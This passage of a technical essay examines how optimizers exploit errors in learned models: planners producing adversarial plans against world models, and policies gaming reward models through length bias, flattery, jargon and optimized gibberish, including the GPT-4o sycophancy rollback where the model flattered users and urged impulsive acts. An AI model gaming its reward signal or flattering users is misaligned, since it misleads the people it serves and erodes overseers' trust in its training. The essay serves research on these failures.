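The remedy supports that reading. Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes added noise from its input, on short windows of recorded measurements and valve settings. Such a network reconstructs familiar windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they subtracted its reconstruction error from the planner's objective. The new plan reached the targets in about ten hours, much faster than the hand-designed controllers, and the actual results stayed close to the prediction. Penalizing unfamiliar plans shouldn't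 have helped this much if the planner had been exploiting isolated errors in familiar conditions.

The same penalty helped on the half-cheetah, where the planner used a PETS ensemble. Without the penalty, gradient-based planning failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states, so averaging over the ensemble gave little protection against a planner that follows gradients. With the penalty, gradient-based planning earned an average return of 12,796. The cross-entropy method earned an average return of 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But agents trained with the penalty from the start learned quickly and then stopped improving after about ten episodes, apparently because it discouraged them from exploring.

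By 2022, researchers treated this kind of failure as common knowledge. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) write that optimized plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories", and suggest that this is why many planners use simple sampling methods instead of gradients. They cite earlier work for the claim and don't measure how often plans fail this way. The problem motivates their method, which trains a generative model on whole trajectories so that planning is nearly the same as sampling from the model.

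### When more data doesn't close the gap

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, did measure it, on a latent world model called DINO-WM, which takes its features from a fixed, pretrained image encoder. The planner's cost is the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of a goal image. To detect exploitation, they executed the plan in the simulator, encoded the final image, and compared the two costs:

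$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the plan ends farther from the goal than the model predicts. On the PointMaze task, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the true one, so $\Delta$ kept growing. With the cross-entropy method (CEM), $\Delta$ was practically zero.

They then tested two explanations. The first is that the planner reaches states that the data don't cover, in which case adding those states should help. They ran the planner, recorded what its plans did in the simulator, and fine-tuned the model on the results, much as PETS retrains on its own trials. The second is that the model responds erratically to small changes in its input. To address this, they shifted recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict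 the original next state. This adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to small changes, which amounts to lowering its Lipschitz constant. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 problems per task, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner | With planner data added | With adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
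| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (moving between two rooms) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Adding planner data helped only on PointMaze, and it did not reduce $\Delta$ there. Adversarial training helped on every task and reduced $\Delta$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause, and that a smooth cost landscape is crucial. The comparison wasn't quite even, since adversarial training used three to four times as many trajectories on PushT and PointMaze, and two passes through the data instead of one on Wall. Still, the results suggest that in tasks where the available data had looked adequate, much of the exploitable error came from the model's abrupt responses.

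### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that sampling instead of following gradients does not guarantee a planner's safety, although Agrawal and colleagues' results could suggest that it does. They ran CEM on released latent world models and executed its current plan after every iteration, not only at the end. Each plan covers 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one state per block. In each iteration, CEM samples 300 action sequences and centers the next batch on the best 30.

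On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 (the standard setting) and 0.28 after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues explain this as a selection effect: some plans have a low predicted cost only because the model underestimates their true cost, and a longer search can keep more of these plans. To check this, they executed 50 candidates from the same iteration. After 10 iterations, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly for model error.

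They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success and the plan fails. This is broader than the strict sense of the word, which covers only isolated errors, because a plan far from the data can also qualify. To get their "adversarial rate", they take the problems that the search solved at some iteration and compute the share that the final plan fails to solve. On Wall with CEM, the search solved 122 problems at some iteration, and the final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

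The table gives the rates for all thirteen combinations Tian and colleagues tested. LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other latent world models. MPPI is another sampling planner. It averages its candidates, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in Reacher, a two-joint arm reaches for a target. The last two columns show the success of the final plan without and with a repair they call the round-trip check.

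| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
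| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost 8% or less. The 0% loss on PointMaze matches the result of Agrawal and colleagues, who found no gap for CEM on the same task and model. Some losses probably don't involve exploitation, because the search can shift a plan from barely succeeding to barely failing. That could explain the loss rates of 6% to 8%, and perhaps part of the 16% on Cube, but not a rate of 52%.

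Most published evaluations would miss the problem because they let the agent replan. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline, and allows further attempts. Under that procedure, CEM reached 0.88 with its second plan.

### Can the model's own predictions reveal a bad plan?

Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. They report AUROC, which is how often a failing plan is ranked as more suspicious than a successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to its nearest neighbor in the training data was slightly worse than guessing, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached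 0.56 and 0.63.

Adversarial plans are a serious problem for any penalty on distance from the data. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of these plans on Wall and for 95% of them on Cube. The planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome looks like the goal, and the goal is a familiar image, so the prediction looks normal whether or not the plan works.

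The planned actions are slightly more informative, at least on Wall, where many were larger than any in the training data. The share of such actions gave an AUROC of 0.63, and limiting actions to the range of the data cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the same limit left the rate at 16%. The adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

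None of these scores uses ensemble disagreement, which tracked large errors well in Lu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots. Tian and colleagues tried disagreement as an uncertainty penalty on Wall, using the released predictor and four retrained ones, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.61. The penalty therefore recovered a good part of the lost success, but the result was still well below what the planner achieved with the round-trip check.

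### How the round-trip check works

The check compares a plan's actions with the movement the model predicts for them. It uses a small inverse-dynamics model, a network trained on pairs of consecutive states from the original data to estimate the sum of the five actions that led from one state to the next. The network can't recover the individual actions, because moving right and then waiting ends in the same place as waiting and then moving right. On TwoRoom, another task of moving between rooms, a network trained to recover the sum explained 96% of its variance, while one trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

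During planning, the world model predicts a sequence of states $\hat z_0, \hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ for each candidate plan $a$, where $H$ is the number of blocks. The inverse-dynamics network $g$ then estimates the action sum for each pair of neighboring states, and the check compares this with the sum $s(a_t)$ that the plan actually contains:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2$$

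The planner adds this mismatch to the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$:

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. The ratio puts both terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets how much the mismatch counts. The rest of the search stays the same. The check only has to penalize bad plans more than good ones, by enough to outweigh the higher scores the model wrongly gives them, so it doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably.

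On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It added 0.2% to the planning time. Even CEM's best iteration, chosen with hindsight, reached only 0.56. On Cube, where limiting the actions had failed, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79, and from 0.70 to 0.81 with replanning.

The check suits tasks in which actions add up within a block, and it helped little on Reacher, where the actions are torques. It brought no significant gain for the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and success with JEPA-WM on PushT dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. With the check, success on Wall fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the planner searched for 60 iterations instead of 30. The planner also optimizes the penalized cost, so it can presumably find plans that exploit errors in both networks.

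### The mislabeled positions behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the released training data. Each example contains a camera image and a stored position. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data was normal. The planner exploited the faulty predictions by choosing actions that were too large.

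Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised its success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions reached a success rate of only 0.42 on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

The study's most dramatic result therefore comes from a model that was wrong in a consistent direction because its training data were wrong in the same direction. This undermines the assumption that measured targets are trustworthy, and it may also explain why the ensemble penalty fell short. The retrained predictors probably learned from the same faulty positions. If so, they shared the error, and their disagreement could only reflect how unusual the large actions were.

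Four of the seven combinations with high rates involve Wall, so the fault may account for much of the total, but it can't account for Cube or Reacher. Cube is the best evidence for errors that are not gradual, because both the actions and the predicted outcomes of its failing plans mostly looked like the training data. However, success on Cube fell only from 0.68 at its peak to 0.64. Better average accuracy doesn't reliably lower the adversarial rate. On TwoRoom, recomputing some of the model's internal statistics cut its validation error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

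### Where the premise holds

The errors of a dynamics model can fairly be called gradual if the model has few, correctly measured state variables, nothing collides, and the planner stays near the kinds of action sequences in the data. This description fails at contact and can fail in latent models. Yet CEM lost at most 8% of its problems on PushT, which involves constant contact and camera images, and 47% on Reacher, which involves no contact. An engineer therefore can't tell from the type of task whether a planner will exploit the model, and has to execute its plans to find out.

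An uncertainty penalty can work even when errors aren't gradual, provided the ensemble disagrees where the model is wrong. This seems to happen at least partly at contact, because separately trained networks smooth over the jump in different ways. An ensemble won't disagree about a fault in the training data, because every network learns it. Tian and colleagues report no ensemble result for Cube, where errors were neither far from the data nor traceable to bad labels, so it is unknown whether disagreement would catch them.

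## What kinds of error do reward models make?

Reward models make at least three kinds of error. They learn biases from their preference data, such as overrating long or flattering answers. They score certain isolated inputs far too high, and usually only a search will find these inputs. They also misjudge text when their training data contains too little like it. The table compares these errors on the points that matter for an uncertainty penalty.

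| Error | Does it grow gradually? | Where does it lie? | Do separately trained models share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bias | Yes, as the overrated feature increases | Within the training data and beyond | Largely, if they learn from the same data |
| Isolated high-scoring input | No | Anywhere from close to the data to very far away | Unclear |
| Misjudgment of unfamiliar text | Probably, but nobody has shown it | Outside the training data | Often not |

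Length bias and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them) are broad trends that anyone can find by counting which answers the labelers chose. People often call them blind spots of reward models, but that term suggests something small and hidden, like an adversarial example.

### Length bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They used three datasets with different kinds of labels. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD consists of synthetic pairs, with one response written to be better than the other. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train a language model against it. The answers got longer every time. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens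 (words or parts of words).

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bucket. If training had improved the answers in other ways, answers of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. Gains within buckets made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. By this estimate, length explains the rest. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

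The training data favored longer responses only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

Even a slight preference for longer answers can produce a large gain in reward, because the policy can lengthen every answer. If longer answers win 55.7% of comparisons, a reward model that considers only length and fits the labels perfectly scores the longer answer higher by $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23. If this difference corresponds to 50 extra tokens and reward rises linearly with length, a policy that adds 130 tokens to each answer gains about 0.6 without improving anything else. The actual gain on WebGPT was 0.82.

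Singhal and colleagues also found that length was one of the few features their reward models learned strongly. The models scored the two answers almost equally on most training pairs. When they made confident predictions, they mostly favored the longer answer, and so did the great majority of their confident mistakes. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

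A longer answer can be more informative, so rewarding length is an error only when the extra length adds nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Developers have since trained reward models to resist length bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each grade-school math question, they generated an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. A model unaffected by length would prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, but none of the five did. An older model, based on DeBERTa, preferred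 the concise correct answer to the incorrect one no more often than chance, but usually preferred the padded one. Several newer models penalized padding and could rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, far below the 2023 figures, although the prompts differ. Length bias is therefore weaker than it was, and its direction depends on the training data. Copies of a model trained on the same data will tend to share the bias, while models from different developers may not.

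### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Length is one of several such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as list formatting or jargon. It then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on each pair. All four models had learned from the same collection of comparisons.

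In a sample of 2,500 of those comparisons, labelers chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models favored lists about as strongly as the human judges did, and their choices differed on only about 15% of pairs. This bias, if it is one, comes from the labels. By contrast, labelers had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time, but on the rewritten pairs the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The models did equally badly on vague answers, which make many general claims and few specific ones.

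Across all five features tested, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. A reward model can therefore copy a preference that people have, or it can turn a weak regularity in the labels into a rule that people don't follow. Either way, the error starts in the data, so another copy of the model trained on the same data is likely to make it too.

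### Flattery

Sycophancy also begins as a slight preference in the data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature had more than about a 6% effect on the probability that humans chose a response, and they also tended to prefer truthful responses.

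They then tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. Each of 266 prompts stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a flattering answer, which argued for the misconception, to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake to the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the flattering answer 45% of the time. People also generally preferred the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

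These rates overstate what a typical flattering answer would achieve, because each answer tested was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The 45% also doesn't separate errors due to flattery from errors due to ignorance. Sharma and colleagues ranked a misconception as hard if Claude 2 considered it likely to be true, and a reward model that doesn't know the truth may choose the wrong answer without favoring agreement.

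Fein and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by using only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model chose the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Qwen (8 billion parameters) | 24% | 96% |
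| Skywork, based on Llama (8 billion) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen (0.6 billion) | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, based on Llama (8 billion) | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The second column of percentages should be 100% throughout, because the models had already answered these questions correctly. The DeBERTa model reached only 60%, so even a correct hint changed many of its judgments, and flattery can't explain all of its 63%. The AllenAI model shows flattery more clearly. It almost never abandoned a correct answer that the user supported, but it abandoned 58% of them when the user suggested a wrong answer.

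The three Skywork models were trained the same way but started from different language models, and all three favored wrong suggestions to some degree. Whether they erred on the same questions matters for an ensemble, but it can't be determined from these averages. Copies that start from the same language model should share more errors than these three do.

Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. This failed for sycophancy, because any change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. Sycophancy is hard to separate from useful agreement because agreeing with the user is often right.

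### Where sycophancy comes from

Other recent measurements suggest that human labels favor flattery only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, in three preference datasets, the chosen responses are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common. The largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, although the models and people disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

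Reward models can still learn to reward sycophancy when a language model replaces the human labelers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports this result for a reward model fitted to labels from the language model Gemma, which labeled responses using a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy in chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. When the models had only learned to imitate example responses, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

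These results don't rule out reward models as a source of the bias. All three families were trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so Yang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of optimizing hard against one. Their results do suggest another way that the members of an ensemble could share the bias. Reward models are usually built from language models that have already been through these earlier stages, so every member may start with the same bias.

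Harder optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. A reward model that rewards both truth and agreement can make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on which of the two is easier to increase.

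### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

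The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift. In this early assessment, OpenAI published no measurements and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data. It also didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward.

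OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that guided the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the users' positive reaction.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users approved of a response. The sycophantic responses were also ordinary conversation, so there was no obvious reason to expect a test for unfamiliar text to flag them.

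### Why a learned bias is not an adversarial example

A reward model can vary smoothly, fit its labels perfectly and still have a large error. The distance bound for dynamics models, $e + (L + L')d$, is useful only if $e$, the error on the training data, is small. That assumption is reasonable when the targets are correct measurements of the next state. A reward model's error, however, is measured against the quality of a response, and the labels may be too high for long or flattering responses. Then $e$ is large, and moving closer to the training data reduces $d$ but not $e$.

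When a reward model overrates a feature such as length or flattery, the error grows gradually with that feature rather than with distance from the data. A model that overrates length will overrate a 250-token answer more than a 150-token one, even though the longer answer may well be more typical of the training set. The evidence for a gradual trend is best for length, because Singhal and colleagues measured reward across the whole range of lengths. Most tests of sycophancy compare a flattering answer with a neutral one and don't vary the amount of flattery. The nearest equivalent to this kind of bias in robotics is the Wall task with its mislabeled positions.

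Length bias affects ordinary answers of every kind, whereas an adversarial example is an isolated error. A learned bias like this is therefore easier for a person to detect, since a few hundred ordinary comparisons will reveal it, but harder to detect with an ensemble whose members all share it.

### Isolated inputs that score too high

Other errors fit the definition of an adversarial example. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave higher scores to optimized gibberish than to reference answers written by GPT-5. The gibberish averaged +33.64 and +43.78 in two experiments, compared with +17.48 for the reference answers, while random tokens scored −3.42.

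The random tokens are the important control because they are nothing like the responses a reward model is trained on. The model still correctly gave them low scores, and none scored higher than a GPT-5 answer, so distance from the training data alone doesn't produce the error. The search found particular patterns that the model rates highly, and someone who tested the model only on random tokens would have concluded that it was safe.

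The reward model also makes this error with confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the smaller of the two leads, about 16 points, corresponds to predicted odds of roughly ten million to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

The control rules out the idea that a reward model's error simply rises with distance, but it has limits. The optimized text consists of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages, whereas the random tokens have no pattern, so the two aren't matched for distance. The result also doesn't prove that a distance penalty would fail. Both kinds of gibberish are obviously unlike normal answers, so a penalty on unfamiliar text could reject both. A KL penalty would probably discourage them too, because a normal language model is very unlikely to write such text.

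Isolated errors closer to the data are a greater problem for a distance penalty. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) covers small changes in wording that keep the meaning but reverse a reward model's preference. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One response suggests breathing exercises instead, and the other says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. The reward model prefers the first response, but after both are lightly reworded it prefers the second. The paper's definition of instability requires that people's preference stays the same, so the reversal is an error. Both versions read like normal conversation, and a measure of distance would hardly distinguish them. The responses without punctuation that Bukharin and colleagues found lie somewhere between these rewordings and gibberish.

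Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also be exploited. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies that scored above 0.9 even though under 4% of their answers were correct. They attribute about 43% of the reward gain to stylistic shortcuts.

It is less clear whether separately trained models share isolated errors. Zhang and colleagues fooled reward models based on Llama and on Qwen with gibberish, but they attacked each model separately, so their results don't show that the same gibberish fools both. Bukharin and colleagues kept only attacks on which their reward models disagreed, so their examples can't show how common shared errors are. The models in an ensemble should disagree about high-scoring patterns that depend on chance differences in training, but they may agree about patterns that reflect something in the data or the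 underlying language model.

### Misjudgments of unfamiliar text

A reward model can also make errors on subjects or styles missing from its training data, even without biased labels or a search. Stiennon and colleagues' test on news articles showed that unfamiliar text doesn't always cause trouble. But when it does, the scores can depend partly on chance differences in training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently on inputs unlike that data, and an ensemble needs this kind of disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

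Tiwari and colleagues tested two process reward models for mathematics, one from Skywork and one based on Qwen. They paired solutions with unrelated questions, without searching for inputs that would score well. The Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Qwen model's score hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into solutions, the Qwen model reduced some scores to near zero but missed many of the errors, and the Skywork model lowered scores less overall.

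On the mismatched questions, a penalty on disagreement between the two models would have caught the error, because only one of them detected the mismatch. But these models differ much more than the members of a normal ensemble. The Skywork model estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, whereas the Qwen model identifies the first wrong step. Ensemble members trained with the same objective and data might all have failed to detect the mismatch.

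Of the errors reward models make, misjudgments of unfamiliar text are the most like the dynamics-model errors that uncertainty penalties are designed to handle. They result from missing data, and more labels would reduce them. By the same smoothness argument, they plausibly grow gradually with distance from the training data, but none of these studies plots a reward model's error against that distance. Scoring unfamiliar text too low steers the policy away from some good answers, but only scores that are too high can be exploited, and an optimizer will favor answers with such scores even if they are rare.

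## Does the difference come from classification versus regression?

The difference between classification and regression explains little of why reward models and dynamics models make different errors. Reward models learn by classifying pairs and dynamics models learn by regression, but engineers can also train reward models by regression, and optimizers exploit regression models in other fields too. The source of the labels and the number of inputs an optimizer can vary probably matter more, though neither fully explains the difference.

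### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear model has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does best to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. If the mean absolute weight is $m$, the score rises by

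$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, this is 0.01 for 10 inputs and 10 for 10,000 inputs. No input changes by more than 0.01 in either case.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the score of the 10,000-input model typically moves by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.1. That is a hundredth of the change the attacker causes, so a model can pass many tests with random noise and still have a large error that an optimizer can find.

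Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read such images. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on randomly perturbed images left this error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

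The argument about these classifiers also applies to regression, because a linear regression outputs a weighted sum too. The argument depends on how many inputs the optimizer can vary. A robot state of 5 or 10 numbers gives it little room, while a camera image or a long plan gives it much more. The plan that pushed Boney and colleagues' simulated reactor past its pressure limit contained 900 numbers.

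A change in score is an error only if the true value doesn't change with it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers the case where the learned and true classifiers are both linear. If their weights point in very different directions, adversarial examples exist even for inputs that the learned classifier places far from its decision boundary. Such a mismatch arises more easily when inputs have more dimensions because, for example, fewer than 10,000 training examples can't determine all 10,000 weights of a linear model.

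Whether linearity explains the adversarial examples of real neural networks is less clear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is roughly linear around an input, and found that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. So although high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples in a linear model, deep networks may have them for other reasons.

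Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why one adversarial image often fools several different networks. Reward models don't clearly follow this pattern. Bukharin and colleagues found a different flaw in each of the three leading reward models they attacked. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. Attacks on that model transferred weakly to others, and attacks on the other two didn't transfer between them. This is weak evidence, though, because they kept only attacks on which their reward models disagreed.

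### What distance means with many inputs

The distance bound for dynamics models still holds with 10,000 inputs, but it permits large errors. Changing each input by 0.01 moves the input vector a straight-line distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. If all weights have size 0.1, the linear model's Lipschitz constant is $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. The bound therefore allows the score to change by up to 10, which is the change the attacker achieves.

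A distance of 1 also doesn't look suspicious. If the inputs were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two ordinary examples would typically lie about 41 apart. A threshold that accepts new ordinary examples would then also accept an adversarial one at a distance of 1. Real data are more structured, so the contrast is usually smaller, but it helps explain why Tian and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest training example did not predict which plans would fail.

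For text, it isn't even obvious what to measure, since words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Counting changed words doesn't work well, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning. Another option is to compare a neural network's numerical representations of two texts, but that network has errors of its own. A KL penalty instead uses a text's probability under a language model, which should catch gibberish but not light rewordings.

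The answer can even depend on where in the process one measures. In the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues, a language model writes a response in natural language, and a mapping then replaces its tokens with others, so the reward model scores gibberish.

The optimizer can also choose from $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Most are nonsense, but no set of comparisons can cover more than a tiny part of the rest.

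### What the preference loss leaves undetermined

The Bradley–Terry loss does have weaknesses that regression on next states lacks. It depends only on score differences, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first response is better. A dynamics model doesn't have this problem, because its target is the measured next state.

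A constant offset between reward models can distort an uncertainty penalty. Suppose that, on a certain prompt, the second of two reward models adds 10 points to every score. The models score one response at 2 and 12, and another at 5 and 11. Without the offset, the scores would be 2 and 2 for the first response and 5 and 1 for the second. But the standard deviation of the raw scores is 5 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the penalty is larger for the response on which the models agree. Engineers can avoid this by subtracting each model's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt before computing the disagreement.

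Training also constrains high scores only weakly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the training signal from a pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's lead in score. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 at a lead of 3 and about 0.00005 at a lead of 10. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on that pair hardly changes the scores. Increasing the lead from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, but it counts as 5 extra points of reward for an optimizer. Under squared error, a prediction that is 5 too high adds 25 to the loss.

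The loss can also push scores too high when comparisons are rare. If a response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, the loss keeps falling however high its score rises. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, where the learned reward can lead a policy to settle on an option worth 0.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* calls this failure the root cause of overoptimization, but it can't be the only one, because length bias comes from a trend across thousands of comparisons. An ensemble might catch this kind of failure. If each copy trains on its own resampled data, some copies train without the lucky comparison and so aren't pushed to score that response highly.

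### Measured targets and human judgments

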